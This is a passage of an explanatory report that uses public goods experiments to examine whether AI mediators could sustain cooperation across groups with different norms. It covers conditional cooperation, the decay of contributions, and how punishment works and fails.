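# Can AI Mediators Sustain Human Cooperation Across Groups With Different Norms?

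## What is the free-rider problem, and what could an AI mediator do about it?

The free-rider problem arises when everyone in a group benefits from something whether or not they contributed to it. Economists call such a thing a public good. Examples include clean air and the output of a work team that shares a single bonus. A free rider takes a share of the benefit while contributing little or nothing. Each person does best by letting the others contribute, but if everyone does this, the good is never produced and they all end up worse off than if they had all contributed. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) lists voting, paying taxes, recycling and fighting corruption among the everyday situations where this problem arises.

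Societies limit free riding in many ways, from tax inspectors to gossip, and what works in one place can fail in another. AI is a recent addition to these methods. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI to divide a shared fund among human players, and other researchers have since had AI systems rearrange people's contacts or join the group as players. Whether such a system could sustain cooperation in groups with different norms depends at least as much on the people as on the AI, and much of the evidence comes from one simple game.

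### The public goods game

In a public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it among all of them. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used a common version with four players, each of whom starts with 20 tokens. A player's earnings are:

earnings = endowment − own contribution + *m* × total contributions

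Here *m* is what each player receives for every token in the fund, no matter who put it there. With *m* = 0.4, a token in the fund is worth 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the four players together.

If all four give everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three give theirs, the fund holds 60 and pays each player 24, so the three contributors earn 24 each and the free rider earns 20 + 24 = 44. If nobody gives, each player keeps 20.

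| Players giving all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A contributor who switches to keeping everything always gains 12 tokens, going from 32 to 44, 24 to 36, 16 to 28, or 8 to 20, depending on how many others contribute. The gain is the same in each case because a token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it and only 0.4 to that player if it goes into the fund. Giving nothing is therefore always best for the individual. But each token held back reduces the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2, twice the 0.6 that the player gains, so the group total falls by 12 with each defection.

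The table also shows the risk of trusting others to contribute. A lone contributor earns 8 and two contributors earn 16 each, both less than the 20 each person would have had if nobody had contributed. In this version, a full contributor comes out ahead only if at least two others also contribute.

*Social norms and human cooperation* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) shows that the same conflict arises with other numbers, as long as the experimenter multiplies the fund by more than 1 but by less than the number of players. If the multiplier is below 1, the group loses money when anyone contributes. If it is above the number of players, each player earns more by contributing a token than by keeping it, so the conflict disappears. With two players who can only give everything or nothing, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse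 if both betray than if neither does.

People usually give something, although purely self-interested players would give nothing. Herrmann and colleagues recruited 16 participant pools, each typically made up of students from one university in one city, and the pools' average contributions over ten rounds ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens. Misunderstanding probably does not explain such giving in Fischbacher and Gächter's Zurich experiments, because they started each session only after every participant had answered ten control questions correctly. But contributions tend to fall over the rounds, largely because many people give only if others do, and then give a little less than the others.

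### When the fund can run out

Every round of the public goods game starts afresh, so a player who lost out in round three still gets 20 new tokens in round four. Fisheries and forests don't reset this way. *Sustainability is possible despite greed*, a paper on managing common-pool resources, defines them by two features: one person's use lowers the resource's value to everyone else, and it is hard to keep anyone out.

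Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, turned this into a game about a common pool. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, an allocator gives some of the units to four players, who keep as many as they like and return the rest to the pool, where the returned amount grows by 40%. The game ends when the pool is empty or after a number of rounds that the players do not know in advance.

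Suppose the allocator pays out the whole pool in equal shares of 50. To refill it, the players must return about 143 units in total, or roughly 36 each, which leaves each player 14 a round. If they return only half of what they receive, the pool shrinks to 140, then 98, then 69. One free rider need not deplete the pool, because three players who return all 150 of their units generate 210, more than enough to refill it. But those three then earn nothing while the fourth keeps 50 a round, and they seem unlikely to accept that for long. When people played under equal shares, only 5% of the groups sustained the pool to the fortieth round.

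Penalties also need more care with a common pool, because a player whom the allocator cuts off has nothing to return and so cannot make amends. In the ordinary public goods game, a free rider can start contributing in any round, because players receive an endowment each round regardless of what they did before.

### What it means for norms to differ

The payoff formula sets the players' incentives but not what they think they owe one another. Fehr and Fischbacher define a social norm as a standard of behaviour based on widely shared beliefs about how group members ought to behave. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) distinguish two expectations within a norm: what a person thinks others will do, and what a person thinks others believe one ought to do. These can differ, as when someone expects the neighbours to cheat on their taxes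 but is sure that they would disapprove of cheating. A cooperation norm is a group's shared expectation about how much members should contribute and how they should treat those who contribute too little.

We can infer a norm from what onlookers with nothing at stake choose to punish. In an experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, a third person watched two others play a prisoner's dilemma and could pay to reduce their earnings. Of 24 onlookers, 46% punished a player who had betrayed a cooperative partner, compared with 21% when both players had betrayed each other. Hardly anyone punished cooperators. The sample is small, but the results suggest a conditional norm, under which failing to cooperate is wrong mainly when the other person has cooperated.

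Groups can differ in how much they expect people to give. Herrmann and colleagues also had students play their game for real money with an added option to pay to reduce another member's earnings. Average contributions then ranged from 29% of the endowment in one participant pool to 90% in another. Norms are only one possible cause of this large gap. People who give little may think that little is owed, or they may think that a lot is owed but expect nobody to give it.

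They can also disagree about what is fair, and therefore about who is free riding. Koster and colleagues studied groups in which one player began with 10 coins and the other three with as few as 2. Suppose the rich player gives 5 coins and the others, with 2 each, give everything. The fund holds 11 coins, which the study's multiplier of 1.6 raises to 17.6. An equal split pays everyone 4.4. A split by coins contributed pays the rich player 8 and each of the others 3.2. A split by the fraction of their coins that people gave pays the rich player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. The rich player gave the most coins but was also the only one to keep any, so an AI told to penalise free riders would need to know whether the group judges contributions by number of coins or by fraction.

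Groups also differ in which punishments they consider appropriate. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* surveyed 22,863 people and found that, in every society, disapproval of an act was associated with approval of confronting, shunning or gossiping about the person responsible. In countries where people rated physical confrontation and ostracism as less appropriate, they rated gossip as more appropriate. The survey used convenience samples, which do not represent whole nations. Still, a penalty that one group considers ordinary discipline could outrage another.

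### What an AI could do

An AI mediator's most direct power is to decide how much of a shared fund each member receives, which changes the payoff formula. If it pays equal shares, a contributor still gets back 0.4 per token and the free-rider problem remains. If it pays each player 1.6 times what they put in, contributing becomes the profitable choice, but the fund no longer shares anything between players, and those who began poor stay poor. Koster and colleagues trained their allocator to look for a rule that players would vote for. In the common-pool game, the allocator could also withhold a player's share entirely for one round or many. Both powers require the AI to control the fund and see who gave what, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but often difficult outside it.

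An AI could instead change who interacts with whom. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) placed 16 people in a network where a player who cooperated gave up 0.05 units per neighbour and each neighbour received 0.1. After every round, an AI recommended making some links and breaking others, and players could refuse. Such a system changes who benefits from a player's cooperation without changing how much the player gives up per neighbour.

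Advice is gentler still. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of people bargaining with one another, distinguishes an advisor, which proposes a move and explains why, from a coach, which comments on the move the person already has in mind. The person decides in both cases. The study's third option was a delegate, which makes the move itself, and the person cannot overrule it on that turn.

The AI may also join the group as a player. Mutzner and colleagues put one programmed player into groups with three people and had it give everything, give nothing, or match the group's previous average. When each player has 100 tokens and contributions are multiplied by 1.5, a bot that gives everything adds 37.5 tokens to each person's earnings in every round, but it doesn't make giving more profitable. Its example helps only if people respond to the larger fund by giving more, and they could just as well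 give less.

Finally, an AI could be a mediator in the strict game-theory sense, a trusted third party that plays on behalf of anyone who chooses to delegate their decision to it. Its move can depend on who has delegated, but it has no power over those who haven't.

In theory, that is enough to remove the dilemma. In the four-player game, the mediator could announce that it will contribute all 20 of each member's tokens if all four delegate, and nothing for anyone otherwise. If the other three delegate, a player earns 32 by joining them and 20 by staying out and keeping their tokens. If any of them doesn't, the mediator contributes none of the player's tokens, so delegating is still no worse than free riding.

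Under this rule, one refusal stops all cooperation, but relaxing it brings back free-riding. If the mediator went ahead with only three people delegating, each of them would get 24 and the person who stayed out would get 44, so everyone would want to be the one who stays out. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) encountered this problem in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a mediator alongside simulated players. When the mediator's only goal was total welfare, players sometimes refused to delegate, either because its aims did not match theirs or because they hoped to exploit those who had delegated. The researchers addressed this by adding training constraints designed to make delegating benefit each player.

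Most evidence on this strict form comes from artificial players. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game, and told them to maximise their own points. The models earned 7% of the possible gain from cooperating without help, and about 70% with a mediator they had proposed and voted for themselves. People might be slower to hand over their decisions, but they have shown some willingness to use personal delegates. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) had participants program agents to play for them in a game where members risk losing what they kept if the group collects too little.

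Most experiments with people use something looser than the game theorist's mediator. From here on, this report therefore uses "AI mediator" broadly to mean any AI system that stands between group members and is meant to raise cooperation by dividing money, changing who interacts with whom, giving advice or acting for members.

An AI mediator needs a policy for free riders. It could exclude them permanently, readmit them after a few rounds, or surround them with cooperators in the hope that they start to cooperate. Researchers can compare these policies within a single participant pool, but that can't show whether the best policy there would also be the best elsewhere. The students in Herrmann's 16 pools all had the same power to punish, under identical rules, yet some groups used it to build nearly full cooperation while others punished the people who were contributing most.

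## Why does cooperation decay in some groups and last in others?

Someone who gives 12 tokens in one round and 6 in the next may have become less willing to give, or may be as willing as before but expect less from the others. We can't tell which from contributions alone. The difference matters because better news about the others could help only in the second case.

### Measuring willingness to cooperate

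Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated the two with a version of the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Each student made two decisions in the four-player game described above. One was an ordinary contribution, made without knowing what the others would give. For the other, the student filled in a 21-row table, writing what they would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20 tokens.

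A four-sided die then determined whose table would count in each group. Suppose the die picks the fourth member, and the other three give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. If the fourth member's table lists 5 for an average of 6, they contribute 5. The fund holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each member, so the fourth earns 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2. They would have earned 27.2 if their table had listed 0.

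Any row could be the one that counts, so generous answers could cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A selfish player should therefore write 0 in all 21 rows, whatever they expect from the others.

Of the 44 University of Zurich students, 13 did exactly that. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Six roughly matched the others' average contribution up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the average rose further, a pattern researchers call hump-shaped. The other three fitted none of these descriptions.

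Later studies with more people found similar proportions. Thöni and Volk reviewed this research in 2018, and *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives their main figures.

| | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, 44 students | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter, 140 students | 55% | 23% | 22% |
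| Thöni and Volk's review, 7,107 observations | 61% | 19% | 20% |

Even someone who always gives half of what the others give counts as a conditional cooperator. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators in the original study matched the others exactly in every row, and most of the rest tended to give less. Across all 22, only 11.9% of entries were higher than the average they were responding to.

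The types also depend on the game. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* found that most people responding to another player's move changed strategy between games. They cooperated conditionally more often when defecting would have gained them less or hurt the other player more. The shares in the table are therefore probably safer to read as describing how people behave in this game than as describing fixed personality types.

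Outside such experiments, nobody fills in a table, so an observer has to guess people's types from what they give. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did this for 2,938 participants in repeated games, using only their first contribution. It classified anyone who gave between 10% and 90% of their endowment as a conditional cooperator, which came to 58.4% of participants. That is close to Thöni and Volk's figure, but the similarity proves little, because a person who gives half in the first round might give half in every round, whatever the others do. An AI mediator that sees only contributions would have the same difficulty early in a game.

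### Attitudes, beliefs and contributions

The table measures what a person would give for any level of giving by others. To predict what they will actually give, we also need to know what they expect the others to do. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, use what researchers call the ABC approach:

*c* = *a*(*b*)

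Here *b* is a person's belief about the others' average contribution, *a*(·) is their attitude, meaning the whole schedule in their table, and *c* is the contribution that results. Suppose two people give 80% of what they expect from others. If one expects 15 tokens and the other expects 5, they will give 12 and 4. Their attitudes are identical, but one gives three times as much. The same could be true of two groups or two countries.

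Fischbacher and Gächter tested the approach by having 140 students both fill in the table and play ten rounds, with new random groups each round. In each round, the students also guessed what the others would give and earned a little extra for accurate guesses. The researchers could then compare what each student gave with the amount in that student's own table for the guess they had made.

The tables predicted contributions imperfectly. Excluding the tenth of students whose tables fitted no known pattern, contributions were roughly 0.44 times the table's prediction plus 0.55 times the student's belief, minus a small constant. So a student who expected 10 tokens, and whose table had a 6 in that row, would give about 8. People were more cooperative in the repeated game than their tables implied. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some gave extra to raise everyone's expectations, which would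 fit the tables' better predictions in the last five rounds than in the first five.

Students were slow to change their beliefs about how much others would give. A student's new belief was approximately 0.57 times their old one plus 0.42 times the average the others had just given. A student who expected 10 tokens and saw an average of 5 would expect about 8 in the next round.

### Why contributions fall

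Suppose that nobody in a group is a free rider, but everyone gives 80% of the previous round's average. If they start at 14 tokens, the contributions run:

14 → 11.2 → 9.0 → 7.2 → …

By the tenth round, contributions are down to 14 × 0.8⁹, or about 1.9 tokens. This happens without anyone becoming more selfish, because each person gives a little less than the others gave, the others see this and do the same, and the small shortfalls compound.

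This example assumes that people expect the others to repeat what they did last time. If beliefs instead adjust as slowly as they did among Fischbacher and Gächter's students, contributions under the same 80% rule still fall, but by about 8% a round instead of 20%, and the tenth-round contribution is about 6.4.

Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to check whether attitudes or beliefs caused the decline in their experiment. When simulated players updated their beliefs as the students had but matched others perfectly, contributions stayed at around the initial 8 tokens. When the players followed the students' contribution tables instead of matching perfectly, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. Imperfect matching caused the decline, and beliefs became more pessimistic as contributions fell.

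Fischbacher and Gächter also replaced all the individual tables with one average table, in which each player gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for every token that the others give on average. The decline looked much the same until the last rounds, and they concluded that differences between people matter surprisingly little. But the average table includes the free riders' zeros, so this result doesn't mean that free riders are harmless. Removing the 23% who were free riders would raise the slope from 0.425 to about 0.55. Contributions would still fall because the slope would be far below 1. This supports their view that free riders speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it.

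### What one player can do

A single free rider can make cooperation decay much faster in a small group that stays together. In the same example, three players each give 80% of what the other three members gave on average in the previous round, and only the fourth player's behavior varies.

| What the fourth player does | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
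| Follows the same 80% rule | 14 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| Always gives 0 | 14 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| Always gives 20 | 14 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 11.4 |

The figures are what each of the three conditional cooperators gives. With a free rider in the group, each cooperator sees two others giving and one giving nothing, which lowers the average they respond to by a third. Their contributions then fall by almost half every round.

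Over ten rounds, the group gives about 250 tokens if all four players follow the 80% rule and about 90 if one of them is a free rider. Only 62 of the 160 missing tokens are ones the free rider would have given by following the rule. The other 98 are missing because the three conditional cooperators cut back.

Even perfect matching wouldn't protect the group from a free rider. Four players who started at 14 tokens and then gave 100% of the average they saw from the others would stay at 14, but if one of the four gave nothing, the other three would drop from 14 to 9.3, then 6.2, then 4.1.

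Groups may differ partly because of who happens to be in them. If 23% of people are free riders and groups of four form at random, about 35% of groups will have no free riders. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study of public goods games in 134 Honduran villages, groups separated into lasting low and high paths of cooperation. Free riders made up 25.9% of players on the low path, and there were none on the high path. Conditional cooperators were about as common on both, at 44% and 50%.

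Some of this is true almost by definition, because the researchers identified free riders by their behavior in the same games, and someone who never gives is unlikely to appear on a high path. The finding about conditional cooperators is more informative. Having many of them did not keep a group on the high path, which we'd expect if they mostly follow what the rest of the group does.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case. One player who always gives 20 tokens stops the decline, and the other three settle at about 11.4. Some evidence suggests that people can have this effect. *When cooperation begets cooperation*, a review of how individuals influence group efforts, describes an experiment by Weber and Murnighan in which consistent contributors led others to give more, and more often.

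*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* followed 94 people through about 400 ten-round games each. Most learned to cooperate until near the end of a game and then betray their partner, and the betrayals came earlier and earlier as they gained experience. But a significant minority cooperated to the last round as long as their partner did. The researchers credit this minority with keeping cooperation stable in the long run.

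In the example, the player who always gives 20 ends up earning 21.7 tokens a round while the other three earn 30.3. A person in that role might well give up, which is one argument for giving it to a programmed player. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, trained an AI player to raise the contributions of three simulated conditional cooperators. Total contributions over 25 rounds were 8% to 9% higher than with four simulated conditional cooperators and no AI. The gain was modest, and the study had no human participants.

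### Evidence from forests and donations

Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, looked for conditional cooperation outside the laboratory, among 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia who depend on a shared resource. An experiment measured how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, and a survey measured how much effort members put into monitoring the forest. The researchers then compared both results with the condition of each group's forest.

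The share of conditional cooperators varied between groups, and groups with a larger share managed their forests more successfully. Monitoring was a key reason. In the standard laboratory game, conditional cooperators can respond to a free rider only by giving less. But these forest users could enforce cooperation by watching over the forest, though doing so was a burden to them.

The researchers did not assign people to groups, so the causation could run the other way, and living beside a well-kept forest might teach people that cooperation is worthwhile. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* accounted for how groups had formed and for earlier differences between them, and still found a link between cooperative values and the state of forests. But the best outcomes occurred only in groups that had both cooperative values and formal rules on using the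 forest.

In *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, Frey and Meier (2004) could be more confident about cause and effect because they randomly chose which information each student received. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich decide anonymously whether to donate 7 Swiss francs to a fund that gives cheap loans to students in financial need, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, both, or neither. The university told 1,000 students that 64% of students had contributed to the funds in the past, and another 1,000 that 46% had. Both figures were true, since one came from a recent semester and the other was a ten-year average.

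Of the students who saw the higher figure, 77% gave to at least one fund, compared with 74.7% of those who saw the lower one. This 2.3-percentage-point difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). But more than half of the students had donated at every earlier opportunity and about 10% had never donated, and a percentage in a letter was unlikely to change either habit. When Frey and Meier accounted for past donations, the estimated effect rose to 4.6 points and became statistically significant. Students who had donated at some earlier opportunities but not others responded the most.

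The evidence would be stronger if the raw numbers differed clearly, but an effect of this size seems plausible. The two figures were only 18 points apart, and students could only donate or not, whereas players in the laboratory can adjust their contributions by a token or two. It is less clear why the students responded. They may have wanted to conform or reciprocate, or they may have taken other people's donations as a sign that the funds were worthwhile.

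In a separate group of students in the study, those who expected more of their fellow students to donate were also more likely to donate themselves. Going by that correlation, raising a student's expectation from 46% to 64% would increase their chance of donating by about 11.5 points, more than twice the effect Frey and Meier found in their experiment. The difference is probably because generous people expect others to be generous too. An AI mediator that raised people's expectations might therefore increase contributions by less than the correlation suggests.

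### Are people just confused?

Some researchers doubt that laboratory players are being cooperative at all. A leading critic is Maxwell Burton-Chellew, who wrote *Selfish learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public goods games* (2021). These critics think many players don't realize that giving nothing earns them the most. Unsure what to do, those players copy the others or assume that matching them must be profitable. On this view, contributions fall because players gradually learn how to earn more.

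One way to test whether people give more when others do out of fairness is to have them play with computers that gain nothing from a contribution. Someone who still gives more when the computers "give" more can't be doing it out of fairness to them. Burton-Chellew and colleagues have run such experiments and interpret the results as evidence of confusion.

Participants had to pass control questions, which rules out gross misunderstanding, but a person can calculate four players' earnings in a given case without noticing that a player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others contribute.

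Other evidence is harder for the critics to explain. Fischbacher and Gächter point out that contributions recovered when James Andreoni restarted the game in a 1988 study. If people had stopped giving because they had learned that it loses money, they should not have started again. Fischbacher and Gächter also had participants in half of their sessions fill in the table before the ten rounds, and the rest fill it in afterwards. If ten rounds of experience cured confusion, the second group should have written many more zeros. That group had 18 complete free riders, compared with 14 in the first, and the overall distributions were statistically indistinguishable.

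Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2017) varied the payoffs. In the standard game, some participants matched others' contributions one for one. In games with different payoff formulas, the same kind of participant did so only when matching made the group better off. People who copy others because they're confused would have no reason to stop when matching didn't help the group.

*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* also found changes in strategy, but these are more ambiguous because random error could produce a similar pattern. A second experiment jointly estimated each participant's error and concern for others, and most participants still placed a clearly positive value on other people's payoffs.

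Confusion probably inflates the number of conditional cooperators, so the 61% in Thöni and Volk's review may be too high. But it doesn't explain the whole pattern, since people who donate to a student loan fund don't mistakenly expect to make a profit. The mix of true and confused conditional cooperators matters for a mediator that gives advice. Telling people what others have contributed could encourage a true conditional cooperator, while explaining the payoffs clearly to a confused one might teach them to free ride.

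### What this means for a mediator

An AI mediator that counts only a free rider's missing tokens will underestimate the problem. In the example above, the group lost 1.5 times as many tokens to the others' reactions as to the free rider's own refusal to give. A mediator could therefore do a lot of good by keeping the other three from cutting back, even if the free rider never changed. Removing the free rider is not enough, because contributions will still fall if the remaining people give 80% of what others give.

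Conditional cooperators who cut back may only want to stop subsidising the free rider. But in the basic game, they can't withhold money from only one person. Each token they keep costs the free rider and each of the other cooperators 0.4. The other cooperators then see a lower average contribution and cut back too.

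## When does punishment keep a group cooperating?

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let 112 students at the University of Zurich take money from individual free riders by adding a second stage to each round of the four-player, 20-token game. The students saw what each of the other three had given and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point removed 10% of the target's first-stage earnings. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, and later points cost more, so assigning ten points to one person cost 30 tokens.

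A selfish player would never pay to punish someone they are about to leave, and if nobody punishes, the punishment stage shouldn't affect contributions. To test this, the researchers reshuffled some groups at random every round and kept others together for all ten. Every student also played ten rounds without punishment, either before or after the ten rounds with it. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

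| | All rounds, without punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, without punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of students gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter found a similar contrast in a second experiment, published in 2002, and attributed the punishment to negative emotions towards free riders.

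Punishment also seemed to make students give more. In the groups that stayed together, students who had given less than everything were punished 125 times, and in 89% of those cases they gave more in the next round. But Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, a review of the evidence, doubt that such figures show an effect of punishment. People who are punished have mostly given less than the others, and a conditional cooperator in that position may give more anyway, just to match them. In two-player experiments that accounted for this, punishment had no additional effect. In some studies, people gave less after being punished.

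The threat of punishment alone seems to raise contributions. When students could punish each other after ten rounds without that option, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had punished. Restarting the game can also raise contributions, so it may explain part of the jump. But all six groups that kept the same members and played in this order gave more in round 11 than in round 1, which was also a fresh start. When other groups lost the option after ten rounds, their contributions fell immediately, even though their game had restarted too.

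### How much punishment is enough?

Most later experiments use a simpler price, at which each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. We can then work out how much punishment would deter someone who cares only about money. Keeping all 20 tokens gains a player 12 tokens, whatever the others do. If *F* is the number of points a player expects after free riding and *C* the number they expect after contributing everything, free riding loses money when:

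3 × (*F* − *C*) > 12, or *F* − *C* > 4

If three people contribute everything and each gives the free rider one punishment point, the free rider's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 35, which is still more than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. If each gives two points, the free rider finishes with 26 and would have earned more by contributing. The three punishers pay 2 tokens each and finish with 22.

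Deterrence depends only on the difference between *F* and *C*, so punishing contributors weakens it even if free riders receive many points. If contributors expect two points each, a free rider must expect more than six to be deterred. This is one reason antisocial punishment, which targets people who gave as much as the punisher or more, damages cooperation so much in the societies where it is common.

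Someone who holds back only some of their tokens gains 0.6 for each one, so deterring them takes more than one punishment point for every five tokens withheld. Fehr and Gächter's students did punish larger shortfalls more. In lasting groups, each token by which someone fell short of the others' average added about 0.4 points to their punishment. The students also punished well beyond what deterrence required. Each point removed 10% of earnings, so three points would cut a lone free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, just under the 32 from contributing. People who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the average received a mean of 6.8 points.

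### When punishment pays for itself

At the simpler price, each point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so the six points in the example destroy 24. If the free rider then contributes everything, the group's total rises by 12 tokens a round, from 116 to 128, and the group recovers its loss after two rounds. It recovers the loss sooner if the punishment also keeps the conditional cooperators from cutting back, and never if the free rider doesn't change.

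The length of the game therefore matters. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students in groups that stayed together at first earned less with punishment than without it. From the fourth round they earned more with it, and by the last round the gain was roughly 20%. Students in reshuffled groups earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that earlier experiments had been too short to show the benefits of punishment, according to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report on their study. They had groups of three play for either 10 or 50 rounds. Over 10 rounds, punishment cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. Over 50 rounds, people with the option to punish earned much more than people without it. Groups with punishment contributed more and needed to punish less as time went on. "So punishment just works as a threat," Gächter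 says in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*.

The threat of punishment probably has to include a real penalty, such as a fine, to keep a group cooperating. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* compared fines with ratings of disapproval that cost nobody any money. Disapproval was less effective over 40 rounds, which gave people a long time to learn that a rating couldn't hurt them. An AI mediator that can only criticise free riders might face the same problem.

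But punishment does not always raise a group's earnings, even in a long game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including its length, the group size and the cost of punishing. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran each version with and without punishment. They compared earnings across versions on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything.

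In the first wave of 320 conditions, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. The second wave consisted of 20 new pairs of games, each run 8 to 12 times. Punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one pair and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another.

One reason for the poor average may be that people already gave 73% without punishment, about twice the share that Fehr and Gächter's lasting groups gave, so there was less to gain. The best predictor of whether punishment helped was whether players could talk, and the effect of a longer game also depended on whether they could talk. These differences arose even though the recruitment methods and software stayed the same. We should therefore check that the games were the same before we attribute a difference between countries in how well punishment works to culture.

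### Where peer punishment goes wrong

Fehr and Gächter protected punishers from retaliation by never telling the students who had punished them and by listing the others' contributions in a new order every round. Outside the laboratory, people usually know who punished them. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* builds on a design by Nikos Nikiforakis, who added a third stage in which players could punish their punishers. In his 2008 experiment, the option to punish did little for cooperation once people could retaliate. In the worst case, retaliation becomes a vendetta. As Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) point out in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, each side then pays to punish and also loses money when punished, and neither gains anything.

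Raihani and Bshary argue that punishment is often a way of competing, so some punishers may not be trying to change anyone's behaviour. Someone who spends 1 token to take 3 from another player gains 2 relative to that player, even if the target never contributes more. This would explain why free riders punished just as much as cooperators did in a one-shot game they cite. It also suggests that penalties might work better if imposed by someone who isn't competing with the target.

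Another difficulty is that punishing is itself a public good. In the example above, each contributor spent 2 tokens to punish the free rider, and each would have preferred the other two to do it. *When Punishment Pays* describes people who contribute but leave the punishing to others as second-order free riders.

Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, designed a game in which one punisher could not make free riding unprofitable. Students in groups of ten could each contribute up to 50 cents a round to a shared fund, which the researchers doubled. If everyone else gave 50 cents, a free rider ended the round with 90 cents instead of 50. Each punisher took 10 cents from everyone who gave too little, so it took four punishers to cancel the free rider's 40-cent gain. After ten rounds, each group left written advice for the next.

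When punishing was free, many people in every group did it. When it cost each punisher 1 cent, the number of punishers in one series fell to zero by the fourth generation, then recovered to an average of five. Contributions tended to stay high throughout, possibly because members could also message the whole group. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who will punish than about whether punishment was necessary.

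People may be even less willing to punish outside the laboratory. Raihani and Bshary report that people often don't punish when they have the chance, and that they can instead stop helping the offender or keep their distance. Laboratory players usually lack these options, which may make punishment look more natural than it is.

### Noisy penalties

Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, found that it matters a great deal whether each punishment point always removes 3 tokens or removes a random number that averages 3. The deterrence condition uses expected penalties, so this difference shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about average earnings. In the experiment, 320 people from 41 countries played online for 20 rounds, in groups of four that changed every round. Each player started a round with 10 units, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed.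 Some participants had a fixed punishment multiplier of 3. For others, the computer drew it at random from between 2 and 4, between 1 and 5, or between 0 and 6.

| | Fixed multiplier of 3 | Random multiplier from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Chance that a player punished someone | 35% | 53% |
| Average spent on punishing per round | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Players who gave at least 8 of their 10 units | 62% | 31% |

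Even the mildest noise reduced the share of players who gave at least 8 units to 35%. Spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 units in the fixed condition to 0.93 in the noisiest. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that unpredictable fines seem unfair and make people spiteful, but they did not design the experiment to test that explanation.

The drop in earnings between these two conditions is statistically clear, though the trend across all four levels of noise is weaker. If nobody had contributed or punished, everyone would have kept 10 units. Players earned barely more than that with reliable penalties, and little more than half of it with the noisiest penalties.

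The experiment varied only how severe the penalty was. An AI could also penalise the wrong person, for example by assuming that someone who can't afford to give is refusing to, and that seems at least as likely to cause resentment as a harsh penalty.

### Enforcing a wasteful norm

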